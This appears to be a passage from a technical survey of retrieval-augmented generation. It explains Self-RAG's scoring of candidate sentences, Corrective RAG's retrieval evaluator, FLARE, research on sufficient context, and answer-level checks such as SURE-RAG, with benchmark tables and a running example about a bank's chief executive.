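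The program scores all the candidates and keeps the best two. It then extends both partial answers by another sentence, again with one candidate per passage, and keeps the best two. With five passages, each round after the first compares ten candidates. This procedure, called beam search, ends by returning the answer with the best score. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) explains that without scoring at every step, errors in early steps can accumulate and lead to a wrong answer.

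A candidate's score is the sum of its probability and three weighted critique scores:

$$f(y_t, d) = p(y_t \mid x, d, y_{<t}) + w_{\text{rel}}\, s_{\text{rel}} + w_{\text{sup}}\, s_{\text{sup}} + w_{\text{use}}\, s_{\text{use}}$$

Here y_t is the candidate sentence, d is its passage and y_{<t} is the answer so far. The critique scores come from the probabilities of the token values. Let P be those probabilities after dividing by their total, so that the values of each type add up to one. Then

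$$s_{\text{rel}} = P(\text{relevant})$$

$$s_{\text{sup}} = P(\text{fully}) + 0.5\, P(\text{partially})$$

$$s_{\text{use}} = -P(1) - 0.5\, P(2) + 0.5\, P(4) + P(5)$$

For example, if the model gives "fully supported" a probability of 0.75, "partially supported" 0.20 and "no support" 0.05, the support score is 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.85. A usefulness rating of 3 adds nothing, and lower ratings subtract from the score. Asai and colleagues also describe a simpler version that counts only the probability of the best value of each type.

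The default weights are 1.0 for relevance, 1.0 for support and 0.5 for usefulness. The three critique terms can therefore add up to 2.5, while the sentence's own probability cannot exceed 1 and is often much lower. For example, a sentence of twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each has a probability of only 0.36. Users can change the weights without retraining the model. They can also apply a hard filter that removes any candidate labelled "no support" before the ranking.

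### The bank example with scores

Suppose a user asks who runs the bank, and the retriever returns two passages that both report that Rao was appointed in 2010 and left in 2015. The model writes one sentence from each passage. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | A: "Rao ran the bank from 2010 to 2015" | B: "Rao has run the bank since 2010" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sentence | 0.40 | 0.70 |
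| Relevance score | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Support score | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| Usefulness score | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Total with default weights | 2.45 | 2.40 |
| Total with half the support weight | 2.025 | 2.225 |

With the default weights, A scores 0.40 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 2.45 and narrowly beats B, the false sentence. B has the higher value on everything except support. If a user halves the support weight, B wins. Poor support lowers a sentence's score, but the other terms can make up for it.

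The usefulness score could also reverse the result. Sentence A does not name the current chief executive, so it resembles the answer about Boris Johnson that got 2 out of 5. If the model gave A a rating of 2 with certainty, its usefulness score would be −0.5 and its total would fall to 1.90, so the false sentence would win with the default weights.

The hard filter might prevent this. Suppose B's support score of 0.35 came from probabilities of 0.15 for "fully supported", 0.40 for "partially supported" and 0.45 for "no support". The most likely label would be "no support", and the filter would remove B regardless of its other scores.

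Asai and colleagues print a real output that is much like this case. Asked for a biography of Rory Tapner, the 13B model wrote that he had been chief executive of Coutts, a private bank, since 2010. According to the passage it cited, he took the post in September 2010 and stepped down in February 2015. The model correctly labelled its sentence as contradictory, but the sentence stayed in the output, so a reader who doesn't see the label gets a false statement with a citation.

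### Results in 2023

Asai and colleagues compared Self-RAG with other systems of the time on four sets of short questions. PopQA had 1,399 questions about obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages got fewer than 100 views a month. TriviaQA had trivia questions, PubHealth had statements about public health to judge as true or false, and ARC-Challenge had multiple-choice questions from science exams. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

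| System | PopQA | TriviaQA | PubHealth | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG 7B | 54.9 | 66.4 | 72.4 | 67.3 |
| Self-RAG 13B | 55.8 | 69.3 | 74.5 | 73.1 |
| Llama 2 7B tuned on the same data, with retrieval | 48.7 | 57.3 | 64.3 | 65.8 |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 50.8 | 65.7 | 54.7 | 75.3 |
| ChatGPT without retrieval | 29.3 | 74.3 | 70.1 | 75.3 |

The most informative comparison is with the Llama 2 model trained on the same questions and answers, but without passages or reflection tokens. It received passages only during the test. Self-RAG 7B beat it on all four sets, by 1.5 to 9.1 points, so the training questions alone do not explain the gain. ChatGPT without retrieval still did better than Self-RAG on TriviaQA and ARC-Challenge.

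A fifth test, ASQA, required longer answers with citations. Its questions are ambiguous, so a good response has to cover several correct answers.

| System | Expected answers included | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG 7B | 30.0 | 66.9 | 67.8 |
| Self-RAG 13B | 31.7 | 70.3 | 71.3 |
| Llama 2 7B tuned on the same data, with retrieval | 31.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 40.7 | 65.1 | 76.6 |

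Self-RAG 7B cited its sources far more accurately than the model tuned on the same data, but its answers were no more correct. Its citation precision was slightly higher than ChatGPT's, but ChatGPT had higher recall and included more of the expected answers.

Checking explains only part of the difference between 66.9 and 5.0. The baseline's training data had no cited passages, and it had to follow an instruction to add citation numbers, which small models of that period did badly. Self-RAG writes each sentence from one passage, so the correct citation number is already known. Both models had also been trained on the task, with 3,897 examples from ASQA.

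These tests also made little use of repeated searching. According to the documentation for their code, Asai and colleagues typically retrieved only once for short answers. For ASQA, they used a fixed set of five passages per question and set the threshold to 0 so the model always used them. The ASQA results therefore depend on how well the system writes from the passages and chooses between candidates, not on its decisions about when to search.

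Self-RAG also stayed closer to its retrieved passages than the Alpaca and Llama 2 chat models did. Asai and colleagues took the PopQA and TriviaQA questions that each model had answered correctly and checked whether the answer appeared in the retrieved text. It was missing in 2% of cases for Self-RAG 7B and in 15% to 20% for the other models, which must have supplied those answers from their parameters.

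This result is only indirect evidence of reliance, because the researchers did not alter the passages to test for it. A model that stays close to the passages and seldom answers from its parameters will also get fewer questions right when the retriever fails. That may partly explain why ChatGPT did better on TriviaQA without documents.

### Which parts of the method helped

Asai and colleagues removed components one at a time to find out which mattered. They used 7B models trained on 50,000 examples, and for ASQA they tested only 150 questions. Two of the variants changed the training. One was trained on questions and answers without passages, and the other on examples that always included the top passage but had no reflection tokens. Both did much worse than the full method.

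Other variants kept the trained model and changed how it produced answers. Always using only the top passage caused a large drop on PopQA and ASQA. Leaving the support score out of the ranking also hurt performance on ASQA, though Asai and colleagues do not describe that drop as large. Much of the benefit seems to have come from training on annotated passages and from having several passages to choose from. The support score, which checks the written sentence, also contributed.

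As expected, increasing the support weight raised citation precision on ASQA and reduced fluency, as measured by an automatic comparison with human writing. Longer and more fluent answers tend to contain more claims that the passages do not fully support. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in search engines.

When a higher threshold made the model search less, accuracy fell more on PopQA than on PubHealth. The obscure facts in PopQA are less likely to be in the model's parameters, so the model more often needs a search to answer correctly.

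### How reliable the labels are

The scores are only as reliable as the labels used in training. The generator learned its labels from the critic, which learned from GPT-4. Asai and colleagues tested both steps, but they compared GPT-4's labels with their own judgement on only 20 examples of each type.

| Token | Researchers agreed with GPT-4 | Critic matched GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | 95% | 93.8% |
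| IsRel | 95% | 80.2% |
| IsSup | 90% | 93.5% |
| IsUse | 80% | 73.5% |

The 90% for IsSup represents 18 of 20 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. If the critic's errors are independent of GPT-4's, its support labels would match the researchers' about 84% of the time (0.90 × 0.935), plus a few cases where two errors cancel out.

The percentages also don't show which errors the critic made. If it mistakes a supported sentence for an unsupported one, the system may drop a good sentence, while the opposite mistake lets a false one through. The 93.5% figure counts both errors equally. The critic could also have reached that figure while doing poorly on unsupported sentences, if these were rare in the test data. For IsUse, the critic mostly confused 4 and 5, which makes little difference to the score.

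GPT-4 also had a rather lenient example of "fully supported" to follow. The sentence in the example lists several uses of word embeddings (vectors that represent words), including text classification. The passage mentions sentiment analysis, which is a kind of text classification, but not text classification in general. Under the instructions, "fully supported" should apply only when the sentence and part of the passage are almost identical, so "partially supported" would have been the stricter choice.

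The table describes the critic, but the generator writes the labels when the system is in use. Asai and colleagues evaluated these labels only in a small study, with 50 samples from the PopQA and biography results. Human annotators mostly agreed with the relevance and support labels. They also judged whether the answers were plausible and supported, but this part of the study excluded outputs that the model had marked as irrelevant or unsupported. It therefore measures the quality of only the answers that passed the model's check.

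Self-RAG sometimes approved answers it should have rejected. When asked who wrote *The Lie*, it answered Sam Harris and cited a passage about *Lying*, a different work with a similar title. It labelled the passage relevant (IsRel) and the answer fully supported (IsSup), and rated the answer 5 out of 5 for usefulness.

In another example, a user asked when Sunday became the seventh day of the week, a question with a false premise. The 13B model answered that the Roman emperor Constantine made it so in AD 321, and labelled the sentence fully supported. The excerpt printed from the cited passage says that Constantine adopted Sunday as a day of rest, but not that this changed its place in the week.

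The ranking formula uses the probability the model gives each label, so these probabilities should be calibrated even when the most likely label is correct. For example, among sentences to which the model gives an 80% chance of full support, about 80% should be fully supported. If the model is overconfident, an unsupported sentence can get a support score near 1 and rank first. Asai and colleagues measured how often labels matched but did not test calibration.

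*Closing the Reflection Gap* (2026) addresses a similar problem in AI agents, which act over several steps and then judge whether they succeeded. During training, an agent gets a reward for succeeding and a bonus when its own judgement matches the actual result. An agent that fails therefore still earns the bonus if it reports the failure, but earns nothing if it reports success. The bonus can slightly reduce task performance, so the method shrinks the bonus as training goes on. The method uses reinforcement learning and judges the outcome of a whole task, so it does not show whether Self-RAG's support probabilities are calibrated, but it does suggest a way to train them if correct support labels are available.

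### What the check lets through

Even with perfect labels, some false or unsupported sentences would remain. Self-RAG chooses among the candidates it has written but does not rewrite them, so if every candidate is unsupported, it still returns the one with the highest score. In the bank example, if the two candidates had support scores of 0.10 and 0.05, Self-RAG would still give one of them as its answer.

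The hard filter could withhold such sentences, but the experiments do not show how well it works. Asai and colleagues tested a variant called "hard constraints", but it changes only the decision to search. It searches when the model outputs "yes" and ignores the threshold. A filter on support would also depend on the accuracy of the labels, and would have let the answer about *The Lie* through.

Some sentences never receive a support label. If the model decides that a sentence needs no search, the sentence gets only a usefulness rating. A sentence can also go unchecked when the model chooses "continue", which reuses the previous passage. In a biography of the film director Sergei Bodrov, the model wrote one sentence from a passage and labelled it fully supported. It then continued with the same passage and added that he was born in Moscow and was president of the Russian Guild of Film Producers.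 The passage contains neither claim, and neither sentence has a support label. The human annotators marked the model's labels as correct because the only support label was on the first sentence.

Self-RAG is also limited by writing each sentence from a single passage. If Rao's departure and Okafor's appointment are in different passages, neither passage can fully support a sentence that combines the two facts, even though the sentence would be correct. Self-RAG can still put the facts in separate sentences.

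Because IsSup measures support, a wrong or outdated source can also produce a misleading score. Suppose the retriever finds the 2012 news story that describes Rao as the bank's head since 2010. That story supports sentence B. If the sentence's support score rises from 0.35 to 0.95 and the other numbers stay the same, its total becomes 3.00, above the 2.45 for sentence A. The program never compares the passages with each other, so the report of Rao's departure does not lower sentence B's score.

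### Later versions and newer models

Several later systems adapted Self-RAG's reflection tokens. *OneGen* (2024) added a token right after the search request. The model's internal vector at that token serves as the search query, so a single model can both search and write. This changes how Self-RAG finds passages but leaves its checks unchanged.

*Learning to Retrieve and Reason on Knowledge Graph through Active Self-Reflection* (2025) applied the idea to knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between people, places and other things. Its model also learned four types of token, which it uses to control retrieval and to judge whether each step along the links is relevant and reasonable. The system stops following steps that fail and scores the remaining paths to reach an answer. This lets it combine several linked facts, which Self-RAG cannot easily do within one sentence.

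*Improving TCM Question Answering through Tree-Organized Self-Reflective Retrieval with LLMs* (2025) describes a system for questions about traditional Chinese medicine, with checks that resemble IsRel, IsSup and IsUse. The model discards irrelevant entries and writes an answer from the rest. If the entries do not support the answer, the model writes a new one, whereas Self-RAG gives an unsupported answer a lower score. If the answer is not helpful, the model reformulates the question.

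Attempts to retrain Self-RAG on newer open models have had mixed results. Zhou and Chen (2025), in *OpenRAG*, compared versions based on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with the original, which is based on Llama 2. The Mistral version scored higher on ARC-Challenge (74.9% against 67.3%), but it was no better on PubHealth and slightly worse on TriviaQA. The Llama 3 version did worse than the original on all three.

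They also compared the Llama 3 version with two ordinary systems that used the same retriever. One used the basic Llama 3 model, and the other used the version Meta had trained to follow instructions. The table shows accuracy with ten passages per question.

| System | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PubHealth | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary RAG | 37.6% | 62.5% | 64.9% | 57.5% |
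| Self-RAG on Llama 3 8B | 37.0% | 57.7% | 64.0% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, ordinary RAG | 52.1% | 73.3% | 71.8% | 75.5% |

Self-RAG training barely changed Llama 3's accuracy on three of the datasets and lowered it on TriviaQA. The ordinary system with Meta's instruction-trained model was much more accurate on all four. Zhou and Chen conclude that this kind of training needs a lot of adjustment for each model and does not reliably work when moved from one model to another.

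The table provides only narrow evidence against the method. *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses the same baselines, reports that the run with the new retriever reused an existing Llama 3 version of Self-RAG. The poor results on Llama 3 may therefore come from one unsuccessful training run. Meta's instruction training also differed from Self-RAG's in many ways besides the lack of reflection tokens.

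These comparisons measured only whether the answers were correct. Zhou and Chen did not test citation precision, where Self-RAG had its largest gain in 2023 over the model tuned on the same data. An accuracy score also gives full credit to a correct answer that no passage supports, although IsSup should count against such an answer.

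## Can checking the retrieved documents take the place of checking the answer?

Self-RAG needs a specially trained generator because the model that writes each sentence also labels it. A simpler design first checks the retrieved passages and then gives them to an ordinary language model. This can catch a failed search, but because the check runs before there is an answer, it cannot catch an answer that misstates good passages.

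Suppose a user asks when Rao ran the bank, and the retriever returns the passage saying that Rao was appointed in 2010 and left in 2015. The passage is relevant and contains everything the answer needs, so even a perfect check of the documents would approve it. The generator may still write "Rao has run the bank since 2010", and no later step would catch the error.

### How Corrective RAG works

*Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used check of this kind, abbreviated CRAG. An unrelated set of test questions has the same name. A small model called the retrieval evaluator reads the question together with one passage and scores the pair between −1 and 1. It has 0.77 billion parameters, against 7 billion for Self-RAG's critic. Two thresholds turn the scores of a question's passages, usually ten, into one of three verdicts. The table gives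 the thresholds for PopQA, the set of questions about obscure subjects.

| Verdict | Condition | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | At least one passage scores above 0.59 | Refines the passages |
| Incorrect | Every passage scores below −0.99 | Discards the passages and searches the web |
| Ambiguous | Anything else | Refines the passages and also searches the web |

The verdicts describe the search results, so "Correct" does not mean that the answer is right. If the best of the ten passages scores 0.70, the verdict is Correct, even if the other nine are poor. If the best scores 0.40, the verdict is Ambiguous. The verdict is Incorrect, and the system discards the passages, only if all ten score within 0.01 of the bottom of the scale. Yan and colleagues chose the thresholds by experiment and used different ones for other tasks, such as 0.95 and −0.91 for biographies.

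To refine the passages, a program cuts them into strips of a few sentences. The evaluator scores each strip, and the program drops those that score below −0.5 and joins at most five of the rest in order. This removes distracting text, but it could also remove evidence. If an article mentioned Rao's departure in a later paragraph that did not name the bank, the filter might drop that text and keep only the report of the appointment.

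For a web search, ChatGPT first reduces the question to keywords, such as "Henry Feilden, occupation". The system sends them to Google, favours pages from Wikipedia and uses the same evaluator to pick out the relevant paragraphs. The generator then writes its answer from the remaining text, and the system does not check that answer.

### What the evaluator learned

PopQA lists the Wikipedia page for each question's subject. Yan and colleagues used these pages to label training data for the evaluator. They counted passages traced through the subject's page as relevant and randomly chosen passages from the other search results as irrelevant. A passage from the right page may not contain the answer, and they acknowledge that the "relevant" passages were not always fully relevant.

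The evaluator judged the retrieval results correctly in 84.3% of PopQA cases, compared with 58.0% for ChatGPT with a plain prompt and 64.7% with worked examples. The comparison favoured the evaluator because it had been trained on the rest of PopQA's roughly 14,000 questions, and because ChatGPT was asked the stricter question of whether the document had "exact information to answer the question".

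Yan and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. The table gives accuracy on PopQA with two generators, the basic Llama 2 and the version trained for Self-RAG.

| System | Llama 2 7B | Self-RAG's 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 50.5% | 52.8% |
| Ordinary RAG, always with web results added | 52.2% | 53.8% |
| Corrective RAG | 54.9% | 59.8% |
| Corrective RAG without the Incorrect verdict | 54.4% | 59.5% |
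| Corrective RAG without refinement | 49.8% | 54.2% |

Ordinary RAG improved by less than two points when it always received web results, so those results alone do not explain the gain. Removing the refinement step lowered the score by more than five points, while removing any one verdict lowered it by at most 1.7. Removing a verdict was a mild test, because questions that lost their Correct or Incorrect verdict became Ambiguous and still got both kinds of text. Even so, cutting irrelevant sentences seems to have helped more than deciding whether the search had failed.

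### An independent test of Corrective RAG

Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, ran the original evaluator with Phi-3-mini, a small open model, as the generator. This corrective system answered 54.4% of 1,385 PopQA questions correctly, against 51.4% for plain RAG, a gap of about 41 questions in a single run. Plain RAG received only the top passage, whereas the corrective system could draw on several. The main run did not search the web, and after an Incorrect verdict the generator answered without any passages. The gap is therefore little evidence about the effect of the web search that gives the method its name.

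Accuracy varied greatly with the verdict:

| Verdict | Questions | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 754 | 78.1% |
| Ambiguous | 379 | 19.3% |
| Incorrect | 252 | 36.1% |

Yalavarthi compares the 78.1% with plain RAG's 51.4% and calls the 26.7-point difference an improvement. This difference does not measure the method's effect, because the 51.4% is an average over all the questions, while the 78.1% covers only the Correct group, for which the search went well. Plain RAG would do better on those questions too, so the fair comparison is its accuracy on the same 754 questions. If the method's whole gain of about 41 answers fell in this group and nothing changed elsewhere, plain RAG would have scored about 73% there.

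In a further run, Yalavarthi added a Wikipedia search for the Ambiguous cases. Accuracy on those cases rose from 19.3% to 23.0%, but overall accuracy fell to 53.2%. If only those answers had changed, overall accuracy should have risen to about 55.4%, so either other answers also changed or one of the figures is wrong.

The evaluator did badly on some kinds of question. It usually gave the verdict Correct on questions about a person's religion, but the system answered only two of the 40 (5.0%) correctly. Yalavarthi suggests that the passages were on topic but didn't state the religion. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science exam questions, the evaluator rated 88.3% of cases Ambiguous. Accuracy there was 85.2%, barely above the 84.8% for plain RAG, because the generator had already learned most of the science.

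To see what drives the scores, Yalavarthi used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each token raises or lowers a model's output. For a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, the word "Henry" raised the score when the passage was the Wikipedia article about him and lowered it when the passage was about mitochondria. A passage that correctly answered "Who directed Titanic?" got a low score, and part of the film's title lowered it. This suggests that the evaluator mostly matches names, which would fit its training, since any passage from the right person's page counted as relevant. But the analysis covers only nine hand-picked cases.

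### Letting the question or the draft decide when to search

Corrective RAG always searches once and then judges the results. Other methods adapt the amount of searching to the question. *Stop When Memory Suffices* (2026) describes a system by Jeong and colleagues that predicts how complex a question is, then chooses no search, one search or several. The paper objects that this prediction ignores what the search finds. The first passage may settle a hard question or lack the decisive fact for an easy one.

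FLARE, which Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, uses the wording of the answer itself. It works one sentence at a time:

1. The model writes a tentative next sentence without using retrieved passages.
2. If every token in the sentence has a probability of at least θ, the sentence stays as it is.
3. If any token falls below θ, the system turns the sentence into a search query.
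4. The model writes the sentence again with the new passages in its prompt.

In symbols, the sentence at step t is

$$y_t = \begin{cases} \hat{s}_t & \text{if every token of } \hat{s}_t \text{ has probability} \ge \theta \\ \mathrm{LM}([D_{q_t}, x, y_{<t}]) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where ŝ_t is the tentative sentence, LM is the language model, x is the question, y_{<t} is the answer so far and D_{q_t} is the set of passages found with the query q_t.

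A tentative sentence that is false makes a poor query. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the model writes that Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania, but he attended the University of Delaware. Searching for that sentence could return pages about the wrong university. FLARE therefore removes the low-probability words from the query, or has another model turn them into a question, such as "Which university did Joe Biden attend?"

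Jiang and colleagues tested FLARE with a GPT-3.5 model on up to 500 questions from each dataset. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions combine facts from different Wikipedia articles, the model got 28.2% right without retrieval, 39.4% with one search and 51.0% with FLARE. Much of the gain over one search comes from searching several times, since another method that did so, by splitting each question into smaller ones, reached 47.8%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Would a pear sink in water?", a single search lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 68.6%, while FLARE raised it to 77.3%. FLARE usually worked best when 40% to 80% of sentences triggered a search. It did not improve results significantly on two other datasets, one of conversations and one of open-ended explanations.

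FLARE depends on the model being unsure when it is wrong. If the model's training text contained many articles about Rao as head of the bank, every word of "Rao has run the bank since 2010" could have a high probability, and the sentence would then stay in the answer without a search. When FLARE does search, the model rewrites the sentence, but nothing compares the new version with the retrieved passages.

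### Relevant passages and sufficient ones

The religion questions in Yalavarthi's test show that a relevant passage may not contain the answer. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a user who asks which laboratory had the room 404 that the "Page Not Found" error is supposedly named after. A passage explaining that a 404 error means the server cannot find a page is highly relevant but doesn't mention a laboratory.

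*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) bases a definition on this distinction. A question has *sufficient context* if the retrieved text contains enough information to give a plausible and definitive answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

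A system can apply this definition without knowing the right answer, so it can use the definition while answering real questions. For the same reason, a text can be sufficient and still be wrong. For example, an undated copy of the 2012 news story naming Rao as the bank's head would count as sufficient for the question of who runs the bank, even if someone else runs it now.

Joren and colleagues had people label 115 difficult pairs of questions and contexts. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one worked example, matched 93% of the labels. They then had five models from 2024 answer the questions, which shows how many errors would get past a perfect document check.

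| Model | Wrong with sufficient context | Wrong with insufficient context | Declined with insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Every model made fewer mistakes with sufficient context, so finding better passages would help. But mistakes remained even then, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash made them nearly as often as they did without sufficient context. The percentages are based on 63 questions with sufficient context and 52 without, so 14.3% in the first column is nine answers. In their larger datasets, Joren and colleagues found that some apparent errors arose because the source disagreed with the reference answer, and others because the model failed to combine facts that were all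 present.

Insufficient passages can be worse than none. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without context and 66.1% when the context was insufficient. The second figure covers only the questions with insufficient context, and those may be harder. Still, models declined to answer less often when they had documents of any kind. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it.

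Withholding every answer that lacks sufficient context would discard many correct ones. Across three larger question sets, the leading models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, and in others the model supplied a missing fact from its parameters.

Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence. A simple statistical model used these two signals to predict whether an answer was wrong, and the system withheld the answers most likely to be wrong. In the better cases, the share of correct answers among those it gave rose by 2 to 10 percentage points. For Gemma on one difficult dataset, adding the sufficiency label did not help.

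Training a generator to decline was less successful. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions and replaced the answer with "I don't know" for 400 that had insufficient context. On the same difficult set, the trained model declined only 2.2% of questions, down from 11.8% before training, and its share of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

### How well systems judge sufficiency in 2026

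Generators still do not reliably decline to answer when evidence is missing. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models nevertheless answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for the strongest commercial systems.

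Chen and colleagues then compared methods that could catch such cases. They built pairs of inputs, one with sufficient evidence and one without. For example, the question "When was Parasite's director born?" needs one passage naming Bong Joon-ho as the director and another giving his year of birth. Replacing the second with a passage about the film's awards leaves two relevant passages but no answer. A method's score is the share of pairs in which it ranks the input with sufficient evidence higher, so guessing gives 0.5.

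| Method | Average score on six datasets |
|---|---|
| FLARE | 0.581 |
| Corrective RAG's evaluator | 0.632 |
| Self-RAG | 0.746 |
| GPT-6 Luna, asked whether the context is sufficient | 0.784 |
| RINSE | 0.837 |

RINSE, their own method, adds three scores. The first measures whether each part of the question matches something in the passages. The second comes from a small model that looks for a stretch of text it scores higher than "no answer". The third comes from the internal state of a 1.5-billion-parameter model after it reads the five best passages together, since the answer may be spread across several.

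FLARE and Corrective RAG scored low partly because neither method was built to judge sufficiency, and FLARE ran on a small model here. GPT-6 Luna could only answer yes or no, so it gave both sides the same label in 26% to 57% of pairs, and each tie counted as half. When Chen and colleagues used passages from real retrievers instead of constructed pairs, RINSE's lead over GPT-6 Luna shrank, with scores of 0.813 and 0.800.

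Ranking two sets of passages is also easier than deciding whether to answer. When RINSE was used to block questions with insufficient evidence, the 12 generators still answered 51.1% of them on average, compared with 63.6% without RINSE. They also answered fewer of the questions with sufficient evidence, 78.3% instead of 86.1%.

A cautious judge does less harm if rejecting the evidence triggers another search instead of a refusal to answer, as in *S2G-RAG* (2026). On HotpotQA, its judge accepted the evidence in 6.44% of the cases where it was insufficient and rejected it in 31.60% of the cases where it was sufficient. Each of those wrong rejections could lead to an unnecessary search.

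The training labels matter here, as they did for Corrective RAG. *TRIO* (2026) had the answering model produce 16 answers from each set of passages, then labelled the passages sufficient if all 16 were right and insufficient if all 16 were wrong. These labels show whether this model can answer, which is useful for deciding when to stop searching. But a model that has already memorised the answer will get all 16 right even from useless passages. Chen and colleagues make the same objection to training generators to decline to answer. On questions about invented news events, which no model could have memorised, four methods that judged evidence by reading a generated answer scored between 0.503 and 0.520, barely better than chance.

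*Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (Zhang, 2026) describes Certify, a system that explicitly checks whether the retrieved passages are enough to answer the question. It splits the question into the separate facts it requires. To say which of two films came out first, for example, it needs both release dates. Certify searches for each fact in turn and checks that the passage is about the right person or thing. A logical rule then determines whether the facts found are enough to yield the answer. If they are not, the system declines to answer and names the missing fact. The rule is reliable only if the system has listed the right facts and matched the passages to them correctly.

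Certify gives the generator only the smallest set of passages that covers every requirement. 80.0% of the answers written from these passages were correct, compared with 56.7% of those written from everything retrieved. So a good document check can improve the answer as well as determine whether to give one. One answer in five was wrong, either because Certify assessed the evidence incorrectly or because the generator used it incorrectly, and checking the documents alone cannot distinguish these cases.

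### Checking the passages together with the answer

*SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) also aims to judge sufficiency, but its system reads a proposed answer along with the question and the passages. It labels the answer "supported" if the passages establish it, "refuted" if they contradict it, and "insufficient" otherwise. Given the passage about Rao, it should label the sentence "Rao has run the bank since 2010" as refuted, which a check run before the answer is written cannot do.

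A trained model first compares the answer with each passage separately and estimates the probabilities that the passage supports it, contradicts it or does neither. Relying on the highest support score can lead to approving an answer when one passage looks convincing but another necessary fact is missing. Averaging the scores can hide a single clear contradiction among irrelevant passages. SURE-RAG instead feeds several features into a small classifier, including the strongest support, the strongest contradiction and how much the passages disagree.

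The system answers only if the label is "supported" and the following score reaches a threshold:

$$s = P(\text{supported}) - \beta u$$

Here u measures uncertainty, including conflict between passages, and β is its weight. If the probability of support is 0.85, u is 0.4 and β is 0.5, the score is 0.65. With a threshold of 0.7, the system would decline to answer.

Qiu and colleagues built a test of 4,026 examples from HotpotQA. In some they kept all the evidence, and in others they removed a necessary fact, substituted irrelevant passages or changed the answer so that the evidence contradicted it. They measured Macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into a score for each of the three labels and then averages those scores. A perfect score is 1.

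| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Averaging the scores of separate passages | 0.6516 |
| GPT-4o as judge, on a sample of 438 examples | 0.7284 |
| One model reading the answer and all passages together | 0.8888 |
| SURE-RAG, calibrated | 0.9075 |

Treating the passages as a set raises the score from 0.65 to about 0.9. SURE-RAG has only a small advantage over a single model that reads everything at once, though its features make it easier to see why it rejected an answer. Part of its score came from retrieval data that the researchers created while building the test, and without that data the score fell to 0.8370.

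The system was most useful when it could often decline to answer. When it answered only the 30% of examples with the highest scores, 16.4% of its answers lacked support, compared with 25.9% for the averaging method. When it answered 70% of the examples, it no longer had an advantage, as 54.6% of its answers lacked support, compared with 53.5% for the averaging method.

SURE-RAG also did poorly outside its own test. Qiu and colleagues measured how well it detected unsafe answers in HaluBench, where the answers are more natural and often longer. It scored 0.3343 and GPT-4o scored 0.7389, although SURE-RAG had scored higher in the earlier comparison. Training on short answers with deliberately damaged evidence had not taught it to recognise the errors that models make in ordinary writing.

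*Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a component of a commercial Google product that checks the retrieved text together with a rough draft of the answer. In one example, a doctor asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergic reactions. The component finds nothing about allergies and requests a search for terms such as "rashes". A language model judged 90.1% of the full system's answers to 824 multi-step questions correct. But the system writes its final answer after the last check, and the description mentions no further comparison with the sources, so an error introduced at that stage could reach the doctor.

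### Why a check of the answer needs good passages

Checking the answer cannot replace checking the documents either. Suppose the user asks who runs the bank now, and the retriever finds only the passage about Rao. A perfect support check would reject "Rao has run the bank since 2010". It would also reject the true answer, "Okafor runs the bank", because the passage never mentions Okafor. The generator could write more drafts, but none that named the current chief executive would pass, so the system can only decline to answer or search again.

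Corrective RAG might not search again in this case. The passage names the bank and a chief executive, so the evaluator could easily score it above 0.59 and return the verdict Correct. A sufficiency check would be more useful, because it could detect that the name of Rao's successor is missing and trigger a search for it.

Yan and colleagues tested how much Self-RAG, which checks its own sentences, depends on retrieval. They randomly removed some of the good search results, and Self-RAG's accuracy on PopQA fell as the results got worse. Accuracy fell less when they combined Self-RAG with Corrective RAG, which could replace poor passages with text from the web.

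## How can a finished draft be checked against evidence and repaired?

Post-generation verification checks a finished text against evidence, then changes it, withholds it or flags parts of it. Unlike a check of the retrieved documents, it can catch a sentence that misreports a good passage. Models still make this error. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard that tests models on summarising a supplied document. In October 2026, the latest systems from four leading developers, including OpenAI and Google, hallucinated on this task at rates between 6.5% and 19.2%.

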